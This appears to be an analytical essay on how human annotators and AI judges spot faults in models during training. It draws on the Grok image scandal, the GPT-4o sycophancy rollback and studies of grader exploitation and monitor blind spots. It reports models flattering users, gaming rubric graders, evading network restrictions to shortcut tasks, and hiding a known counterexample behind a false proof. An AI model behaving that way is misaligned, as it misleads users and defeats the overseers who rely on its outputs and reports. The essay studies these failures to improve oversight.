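In late December 2025, many people on X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center estimated that there were about 3 million sexualized images of all kinds in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

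Reports soon followed that staff had foreseen this. They trace back to a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as other people familiar with Musk's thinking. The Independent's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, for example, mostly retells the Post's story, so the two articles should count as one piece of evidence about the warnings.

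Someone who worked with Grok's image generator told the Post that they had often seen requests to "undress" a person since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The first two links therefore held easily, at least six months before the images spread widely on X.

xAI's instructions made annotators less likely to report the behavior. The company had originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, to avoid teaching Grok how to make it. A rule like that also keeps people who might object from reviewing the material. By the summer of 2025, the protocol had changed, and the worker on the image generator heard that labeling AI-made nude images of people was fine. Labeling these images was now ordinary work, so an annotator could reasonably conclude that the company wanted the image generator to make them.

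In spring 2025, xAI asked members of the team that oversaw its annotators to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and violent content. Former employees told the Post that the waiver alarmed some of them, who suspected that xAI was now willing to produce whatever would attract users.

The clearest warnings came from safety staff at X, who were not annotators. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that these teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The X teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December. xAI added its image-editing tools to X that month.

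Users had complained as well. A June 2025 post on X about Grok undressing women in photographs got more than 27 million views. On January 1, 2026, another user called it irresponsible to offer such a feature without protecting children. Gold (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that an xAI employee thanked the user for flagging the problem and said the team was looking into it. X first responded officially that Saturday, after nearly a week of public anger. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes the response as a threat to suspend users who made illegal images, with no change to Grok.

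The company did not restrict image generation to paying users until later in January. It then announced that it would block users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. The Post found that people in the United States could still make these images in the Grok app. The first restriction came about seven months after the widely read complaint in June.

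The company disputes that it was slow. It said it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, which covers lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the weak safeguards were deliberate and that xAI removed standard protections to win users. Gold had earlier quoted one source as saying that Musk resisted guardrails for Grok inside the company.

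If Virginia is right, xAI already knew what Grok would do and accepted it, so the behavior was not really unexpected and better reporting by annotators would have changed little. But xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children, so at least some of the outputs broke its stated rules. Even in the company's version of events, people had noticed the problem long before it acted.

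The Post's sources spoke after the scandal, so hindsight may have shaped their memories of being worried. The 90 percent figure is one person's estimate from memory, and neither Musk nor xAI answered the newspaper's detailed request for comment. The June complaint is stronger evidence because it was public at the time. The Business Insider report is also stronger evidence because it appeared three months before the scandal, but it covered explicit material in annotators' work generally, not the editing of photographs of real people in particular.

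### A rater's letter about Bard

The best-known warning from a paid annotator to someone outside the company came in May 2023, when Ed Stackhouse wrote to two US senators who were leading a hearing on AI. Stackhouse rated answers by Google's chatbot Bard as a contract worker for Appen, a Google vendor. The letter warned that the pace of work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product, according to a Guardian article that Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

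Stackhouse was warning more about the inspection than about the model. He complained that raters often had too little time to evaluate longer answers and so could miss errors, which would be a weakness in the second of the four links. Google could have tested this claim by giving some raters more time and counting how many more errors they found.

In a later statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union, Stackhouse described automated account locks, which also affect incidental reports. Raters could hand back a task they didn't have time to do properly, but the system might lock the account of anyone who did so too often or worked too slowly. A locked account meant no paid work for days or weeks. Most raters, he wrote, therefore rated as accurately as they could in the time they had, which left "dangerous gaps".

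Stackhouse said he went to Congress because Google refused to meet the raters to discuss their working conditions or the quality of the product. Google told Fortune (2023) that some workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead, and that it had other ways to promote accuracy. A rater assigned to judge tone who noticed a false statement about a drug dose would have needed another way to report it.

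About two weeks after the letter, Appen fired Stackhouse and several colleagues. Six workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the company had dismissed them illegally for organizing, and the Alphabet Workers Union announced charges against Google and Appen as joint employers. As with the later dismissals at GlobalLogic, the timing doesn't prove that the letter led to the firings, because the workers had been campaigning for better pay and conditions for nearly a year.

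Some Google employees had objected to Bard earlier and more directly. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* summarizes internal documents seen by Bloomberg, in which several employees warned before the March 2023 release that Bard's answers were poor, wrong and potentially dangerous. One called Bard a "pathological liar", and another, according to the Bloomberg report, said it often gave dangerous advice on subjects such as landing a plane. Google released Bard even though these employees had seen its outputs, could describe what was wrong with them and worked for the company that could fix them.

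### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and later gave an unusually full account of a warning from in-house testers. The update made the model sycophantic, or inclined to please users rather than be honest with them. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported, including praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick and support for someone who had stopped taking medication.

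OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Offline tests used fixed sets of prompts to measure the model's personality and its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block a launch. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new model and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

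OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy.

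The testers told the people deciding on the launch about their misgivings, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics and went ahead. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

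The good results from users were less independent of the training than they looked. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so any flattery that training had rewarded was likely to improve the test results too.

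The testers were less exposed to this problem because their job was to judge the model against OpenAI's written standards, which explicitly prohibited sycophancy. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially if that person is a user. A paid annotator reading someone else's conversation might therefore have spotted the flattery more easily than the user did. This is a guess, because OpenAI's account concerns its own experts and doesn't mention comments from paid annotators.

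Averages could also have hidden the fault. Lambert suggests that the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. In that case, the offline scores and the testers could both have been right, and a tester who happened to ask for advice about a quarrel would have been more likely to notice the fault than one who asked for a spreadsheet formula.

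OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when they were hard to measure and A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy before launches, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. This would give qualitative reports something close to the power to block a release, although the company would still decide when to act on them. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

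### How much weight a vague warning deserves

It is easy to conclude from this episode that OpenAI should simply have listened to its testers. But Lambert notes that models which feel strange are common, and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them. A tester can end up trying to talk themselves into believing that a model is good or bad. Whether unease should stop a launch depends on how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine:

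P(serious fault, given unease) = sb / (sb + a(1 − b))

Here b is the share of updates with a serious fault, s is the chance that testers feel uneasy about a faulty update, and a is the chance that they feel uneasy about a sound one. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and that testers sense eight of those ten. The value of their warnings then depends on the false alarms:

| Sound updates that make testers uneasy (a) | Updates held back, out of 100 | Share of those with a serious fault |
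|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 47% |
| 30% | 35 | 23% |
| 60% | 62 | 13% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not include the real ones. The company mentions five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but not how many had felt off to a tester. If testers had complained about all five, their unease in April 2025 was nearly worthless as a signal, but if they had never complained before, ignoring it was a much worse mistake.

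The testers' warning looks more precise in hindsight than it was. "Slightly off" could also have described a model that had become too curt or too wordy, or that used too many lists. Once users had posted their conversations, the fault was known, and the testers' remark seemed to point to it. OpenAI wrote its account after that, and said the testers had hinted at something important. Its admission that it overruled them is believable because it was embarrassing, but the account is weaker evidence that they had detected sycophancy in particular.

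A false alarm is less disruptive if the response is milder than canceling the launch. OpenAI could have held the update for a day and asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that had bothered them. Several examples of the model praising bad ideas would have given colleagues something more measurable than a feeling. Specific complaints don't guarantee action, though. Employees who objected to Bard pointed to wrong and dangerous answers, and Google still went ahead.

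### Why the public cases are mostly failures

Nearly all of these cases end badly, but this does not mean that developers usually ignore warnings. When an annotator reports a problem and the developer fixes it, nobody has much reason to tell a newspaper, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. The developer might mention the fix briefly in a research paper, as Anthropic did with the slow models and Meta with Llama 2's rhymes. People whose warnings lead to no change have more reason to speak to a reporter, especially if the company has laid them off.

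Suppose annotators make 100 serious reports, and developers act on 80 and ignore 20. If one in 80 of the reports they act on becomes public, and one in four of the ignored ones does, the public will hear about one report that was acted on and five that were ignored. Developers would seem to act on 17 percent of reports instead of 80 percent.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Newspapers report only cases in which someone noticed something strange and was willing to talk about it. They miss the annotators who noticed but just pressed Skip, and those who never noticed. The public record therefore makes developers look less responsive than they may be, and makes human readers look more observant.

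The reports are also selected by subject, since journalists have more reason to write about sexual images of children than about an overused phrase. Annotators may be reporting a model's verbal habits every week, with good results, without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Some large faults also get through with no sign of a complaint, as with the copying summarizer and the reversed reward.

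Legal cases won't necessarily correct these biases. Rankin notes that the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so for now they mostly repeat evidence the press had already selected. Internal documents disclosed in court could add new evidence if they included routine reports as well as alarming ones. With a complete log of annotators' flags, including what each one described and what the developer did about it, researchers could calculate the share of flags that led to action and the rate of false alarms. They can't calculate either figure from the press accounts, which report the number of workers who spoke, not the number of flags they raised.

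The cases in the table also involve readers in very different positions. Only the first three rows concern paid annotators, and only one of those three is about a model's output.

| Who noticed | Kind of reader | What they noticed | Whom they told | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2022 | Paid annotators | Slow models | Researchers | Higher pay | Unknown |
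| xAI's tutors, 2025 | Paid annotators, employed by the developer | Sexual requests and some illegal outputs | Internal system, managers, later the press | xAI quarantined flagged items | Unknown |
| Bard rater, 2023 | Paid annotator, employed by a vendor | Too little time to check answers | Two senators | Google defended its process; Appen fired the rater | About two weeks to the firing |
| Meta's researchers, 2023 | In-house | Worse rhyming | Their own team | Changed the training data | By a later version |
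| Google employees, 2023 | In-house | Wrong and dangerous answers | Colleagues, in internal messages | Google released Bard | No delay reported |
| X's safety staff, 2025 | In-house | Risk of illegal sexual images | Management | Restrictions after a public outcry | Unknown |
| GPT-4o testers, 2025 | In-house | Model felt slightly off | People deciding on the launch | OpenAI launched, then withdrew the update | Four days from rollout to rollback |
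| X users, 2025 | Users | Grok undressing women in photographs | The public | Restrictions in January 2026 | About seven months |
| ChatGPT users, 2025 | Users | Flattery and harmful encouragement | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI withdrew the update | Within four days |

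## What is lost when a model gives the feedback

Suppose a policy in training starts ending its cover letters with an insult to the applicant. Under human labeling, two of these letters might reach an annotator, who might read to the end, wonder what has gone wrong and tell someone. Under AI feedback, the two letters go to another model, often called a judge, which picks the better one, and its choice goes straight into the training data.

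### How much the judge reads

A judge processes every word of the answers it receives, whereas the participants in De Langis and colleagues' reading experiment tended to skip the end of the weaker answer. It is also cheap enough to score every training sample, as it does in rubric-based reinforcement learning. There, the judge, or grader, checks each answer against a written list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. A model can therefore do far better on the first link than annotators did.

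The benefit depends on which outputs the developer sends to the judge. In the constitutional AI experiment, the feedback model labeled only answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A reward model then scored the policy's answers as it trained on about 1.28 million prompts, only 14 percent of them written by people. The feedback model never judged what the policy wrote later in training, so it had the same gap as annotators in offline collection. Bai and colleagues expected that AI feedback could eventually label fresh outputs too, which would automate the regular rounds of labeling that annotators had done.

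Models can also write far faster than people can read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an evaluation of OpenAI's models in July 2026. About 1,200 agents, which are models working through tasks on their own, sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute around the clock. The incident is useful here only as a measure of volume, because preference annotators would not have been reading messages from an evaluation even if OpenAI had used human labels for all its training.

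METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. At ten seconds per message, each of them would have needed about 65 hours just to read the messages. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They handed much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Errors that models share

A current model would probably recognize an insult in a cover letter, but it is more likely to miss a mistake that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by using some models' answers to grade others. When the judge and the other model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that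 models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) · correlation)

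For k = 9, the result is 2.18, so the nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. With the same correlation, a panel of 100 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

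People share blind spots too, and Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can train a policy to exploit them. But a person's blind spots are less likely to match a model's from the start, so a human reader should catch some errors that a whole panel of models misses.

### Judges that favor their own outputs

Researchers have also found that judges often favor their own answers, or those of closely related models, which they call self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it with a ratio:

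self-preference = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

If a judge wrongly passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of other models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A lenient judge that wrongly passes 15 percent of both has a ratio of 1.

The team tested 12 judges on tasks where a program could check the right verdict, such as whether an answer contained commas after the user had forbidden them. Even then, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass an answer if it was their own. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20, on programming problems, but 97 percent of its verdicts there were right, so the ratio is based on few mistakes. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Some judges showed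 no self-preference, and Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own answers than on other models'.

On HealthBench, criteria that penalize something bad were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria that reward something good. This is a problem for early warning, because a rule against insults would be a criterion that penalizes something bad.

The size of the self-preference effect is disputed. When a question is hard, a judge may choose between two answers almost at random, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty. Half of the results lost statistical significance. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that larger models tend to show less self-preference than smaller ones.

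Some of models' apparent preference for their own answers seems to be real, since Pombal and colleagues still found it after controlling for question difficulty. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight judges ranked their own medical answers more favorably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about eight percent of the bias, and judges favored answers from their own model family about as much as they favored their own. If a developer uses one of its models as the judge when training another, that judge may therefore penalize the trained model's habits less than an outside judge would.

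### What the judge can report

In the constitutional AI experiment, the feedback model's prompt ended with "The answer is:", which left as little room for an unexpected remark as an annotator's label does. But an annotator can also write to a researcher, complain to a colleague or, like some of xAI's tutors, talk to a reporter. A feedback model can send a message only if the developer has given it a way to do so.

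Many judges now write explanations, which could in principle contain a warning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a grading prompt that asked for a yes/no verdict on each criterion and an explanation of why the answer met or failed it. If the criteria for a cover letter concern the applicant's experience and the length of the letter, no explanation would need to mention the insult. Even if one did, the training software would use only the verdicts, so a person or program would have to search the explanations to find the warning.

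### Policies that exploit their graders

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three even more capable models from different companies checked the results but did not influence training.

At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three checking models rejected:

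| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The grader gave credit for criteria that had not been fully met, even though it had access to every full answer. In 36 percent of these false credits, the answer met only part of the criterion. In another 35 percent, the grader credited something the answer left out or only implied, and in the remaining 29 percent, the answer matched the criterion too loosely. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

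This also affects the fourth link, because an exploited grader makes training look successful. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising until the end of training or close to it, although the checking models' scores had peaked much earlier. The medical model trained with this grader scored best on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A developer who watched only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop. A reader's complaint would at least have given them a reason to doubt that reward.

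*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same problem in other medical and science training runs, where policies learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw themselves so that they would know what the policy was exploiting. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had one of four features: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. When the model learned to praise its own medical answers, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

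The policy tended to exploit features sooner if they already appeared in good answers. Phrases of blessing took over after 68 steps in the medical run, while self-praise took 460. This makes early detection harder for any reader, human or model, because the first exploits look the most like good work.

Exploits of this kind can also be hard to see in a single answer. Wang and colleagues tried two monitors that examined each training step separately, and both missed the exploit in three of the six runs. Agents that could compare answers from early and late in training found it in all six. Judges normally evaluate each answer without access to earlier ones, so they can't detect changes in a model's answers over time, though they also can't get used to its habits as annotators can.

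### Boilerplate in the constitutional models

Bai and colleagues reported that over-trained constitutional models used stock phrases of comfort and could respond too harshly to harmful prompts. A judge choosing the less harmful answer would not necessarily penalize either fault, since a scolding or an extra sentence of reassurance seldom makes an answer more dangerous.

The paper doesn't identify who first noticed these faults, or whether a drop in some score led the researchers to look. The evidence suggests that people found them by reading answers, since the researchers printed examples of the boilerplate and described their remedies as improving the answers "qualitatively", without giving a measurement. Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the models for the paper, so they may have seen the same phrases, but the paper mentions no comments from them.

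Someone had to describe the harshness before it could be corrected. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers and overreactions, and the feedback model could then apply the new principles to new pairs. They also found that when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it became overconfident and gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. These labels taught the policy to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent gave better results.

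AI feedback therefore didn't prevent people from discovering these faults, because researchers were still examining the outputs. The risk of missing such faults is greater when a developer relies on the judge's scores instead of examining the outputs.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

The goblin habit spread much further before anyone found its cause. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

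A few months later, users and employees noticed that GPT-5.4 mentioned these creatures much more often. A second investigation, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, traced the habit to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favor the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets checked.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first check, and removed the reward from training. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them. OpenAI also found that the model had similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

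The account mentions no annotators and doesn't specify whether a model, a program or a reward model trained on human labels produced the Nerdy reward. It is therefore weak evidence about AI feedback in particular. Annotators might well have liked the goblins, since OpenAI says a single one could be charming. But the warning came from people using the model for other purposes, not from the reward or the usual tests. A model could find the cause once those people had told it what to look for.

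### Losses caused by the prompt

Some of these losses would disappear if the developer asked the judge a different question. The clearest evidence is a further test by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which three leading models compared the original medical model with the version trained by the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not.

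The judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but almost three points lower for conciseness, about one point lower for relevance and slightly less than one point lower for factual correctness. These judge models could detect the faults, but the rubric had made their verdicts depend on other qualities. People did not make this comparison, so it doesn't show which version they would have preferred.

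The rubrics explain much of the difference. In the sample the researchers examined, 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6 percent to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly notes that if a rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate it without losing any reward.

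A judge can also miss a fault because the developer hasn't given it enough information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), hiding the task from the judge impaired its evaluations, and hiding only the constraints on the answer impaired them nearly as much. Companies often put such constraints in a system prompt that the judge never receives. An annotator without that information would have the same difficulty but could ask for it.

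None of these failures shows that a person has to do the judging. A model given an open question, the full instructions and a place to write comments might report the insult in the cover letter. If it could also see older answers, it might report that the insults were new.

### Losses caused by removing people

Shared errors and self-preference are harder to blame on the prompt. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers without the rubric. Pombal and colleagues found the bias even where the criteria left nothing to interpretation. A panel of judges reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A developer can choose a better judge, but if every candidate misses the same fault, only a reader who isn't a language model is likely to find it.

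People can also report problems through channels the developer doesn't control. The Bard rater wrote to two senators, and the xAI workers spoke to Business Insider. A model judge has only the channels its developer has built for it, so better prompting won't help if the company knows about a problem and prefers to keep it quiet.

### The case for replacing human readers

Annotators may not have contributed much, which would strengthen the case for AI feedback. They read only a small share of the outputs, and probably skimmed many of those and missed bugs that models caught. Several of the warnings that became public changed nothing for months. If annotators' reports would have gone no further than a manager at the vendor, the developer loses little by replacing the annotators with a model that reads every output.

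Human labels can also cause the faults that people are supposed to catch. Anthropic's earlier models learned harmlessness from crowdworkers' choices and often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers. The constitutional models were almost never evasive, though they also produced boilerplate.

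Annotation work can also be unpleasant or harmful, as it was for some of xAI's tutors and Google's raters. When a model labels a harmful answer, a person doesn't have to read it. That benefit is certain, while most of these answers would never have led to a useful warning even if a person had read them.

According to the detection formula, a less observant reader can compensate by reading more answers. If an insult appears in one answer in 10,000, annotators who read 44,000 answers and report 5 percent of the insults they see have about a 20 percent chance of alerting the developer. A judge that reads a million answers, and has a place to report anything strange, would have a 63 percent chance even if it reported only 1 percent of the insults, and a chance of over 99 percent if it reported 5 percent.

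But if the judge can't recognize the fault, giving it more answers to read won't help. The annotators' 20 percent would then be the only chance of a warning before release, and a developer that had replaced them would have given up that chance without seeing any change in the scores.

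## Ways to keep an early warning without human labels

A developer that gets its preference labels from a model can still pay people to read what the policy writes. It can also ask a model to report anything strange, sort large sets of transcripts into groups to find new patterns, and let whoever finds a problem stop training. Most evidence on these methods comes from developers' staff and researchers who study AI agents, and little of it concerns paid annotators.

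### People reading random training samples

The most direct replacement for annotators is scheduled reading. At set points in training, a person reads a random sample of the policy's latest answers and notes anything that seems wrong. The reader doesn't have to choose a winner, so a fault in every answer is as easy to report as a fault in one. They also have no reason to skim the end of an answer because it already looks worse than another.

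At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 21 hours to read a thousand 300-word answers, which would cost around $1,040 at $50 an hour. The 44,000 responses in Anthropic's last batch of comparisons from 2022 would take 917 hours if they were as long. Annotators did that much reading because the developer was buying labels, and few developers would pay for it just to get an occasional warning.

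If the reader finds nothing, the developer can work out how common an unnoticed behavior could still be. Under the detection formula, N answers have a 5 percent chance of producing no report when pq is about 3/N. With 1,000 answers and a reader who notices and reports half of what appears (q = 50 percent), p is 0.6 percent, or about one answer in 170. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against behaviors more common than that, but it provides almost no evidence against the insult that appears in one answer in 10,000.

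Spreading the reading across a training run makes it more useful. The same 21 hours would cover 50 answers at each of 20 checkpoints, or about an hour per checkpoint. The same reader has a 99.5 percent chance of reporting a habit at the next checkpoint if it has spread to a fifth of all answers, but only a 22 percent chance if it appears in 1 percent. This schedule therefore suits faults that spread to many answers, such as the stock phrases of comfort in the over-trained constitutional models. A reader who keeps the earlier samples can also check whether a phrase is new.

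*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measured how many actions by agents working on programming tests someone would have to read, choosing at random, to reach a clear case of cheating. An action is a step such as running a command or editing a file. On average it took about 6 actions where 17.3 percent of actions were cheating, 29 where 3.3 percent were, and 91 where 1.1 percent were, which is close to one divided by the share of cheating. The researchers used fixed rules to identify the cheating, so these figures assume a reader who recognizes every case. Someone who recognized half of them would need to read about twice as many actions.

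An agent's full transcript is much longer than a chatbot's answer. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a model being trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens, or roughly 37,500 words, which would take a person more than two and a half hours to read. Reading a thousand of them would take one person over a year of full-time work.

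Published examples of open-ended human reading are small. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts, almost the same amount as in the example above. But the transcripts came from simulated conversations with an auditing model, not from training, and the staff were checking whether Opus 4 had recognized that it was being tested.

Anthropic also told employees to spend at least an hour each exploring Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shortly before launch, and to report anything surprising. They filed over 100 formal issues and raised a similar number informally. The reports described flattery, invented facts and false statements about code output, but no major alignment concern that the existing tests had missed. The company called this "weak assurance", because it mainly covered how its own staff use the models.

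Some training faults leave no sign that a reader could notice. The nonprofit Redwood Research describes one in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. A single transcript looks the same whether or not the reward function received the reasoning, so catching this fault requires checking the training software.

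### Asking a model whether anything is strange

A model can read far more transcripts than people can, and a developer doesn't have to restrict it to a rubric. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the reinforcement learning process. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them and scored each summary for how surprising or concerning the behavior was. Several researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes another training data review.

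The most notable finding for Mythos Preview was a form of reward hacking in which the model got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. A person who read 1,000 random episodes without missing anything would have had a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt and a 10 percent chance of seeing a success. A sample of 300,000 episodes would contain about 150 attempts, about 30 of them successful.

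The review also found smaller oddities of the kind an annotator might report. The model retried a failed action hundreds of times, switched languages in the middle of code, and kept producing degenerate text after finishing a task. A rubric for a programming task probably wouldn't mention any of these. But most of them resembled behavior that Anthropic had seen while training earlier models, so they are weaker evidence that the method finds completely new behavior.

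A similar review of Opus 4 exposed a mistake by the developer as well as a fault in the model. Anthropic examined a sample of training behavior with Clio and Docent, two tools for analyzing large sets of transcripts, and found that it had accidentally given the model impossible tasks. One was to prove that this inequality holds for all real numbers:

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z) · (x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

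If x, y and z are all −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 0, so the statement is false. The model found this counterexample in its reasoning but left it out of its answer and gave a plausible-looking proof instead. A judge that received only the final answer would have had to find the error itself.

Asking a model an open question about a transcript doesn't help if the model classifies the behavior as normal. In SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix known software bugs, some agents ran *git log*, a command that displays a project's history, and copied the fix from there. Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious. Its response described the command as "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the exploit, the same model flagged the action.

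This single action isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. But Anthropic relied on the same model to review Mythos Preview's training, and that review could have missed exploits that looked like ordinary work.

Summarizing can also remove evidence of unexpected behavior. In the Diplomacy project, one model summarized each game, then each batch of games, and a second model looked for changes during training. It picked up broad strategies, such as alliances against Germany, but largely missed verbal habits, such as speaking like an emperor. A summary of a conversation about tax returns would probably also leave out an irrelevant mention of a goblin.

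Naming the fault helps some models more than others. Zhong and colleagues asked four models to score transcripts for cheating, first with general instructions and then with six examples of cheating added. The table gives the chance that each model would score a cheating transcript as more suspicious than an honest one:

| Model reading the transcripts | General instructions | With six examples |
|---|---|---|
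| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 68.4% |
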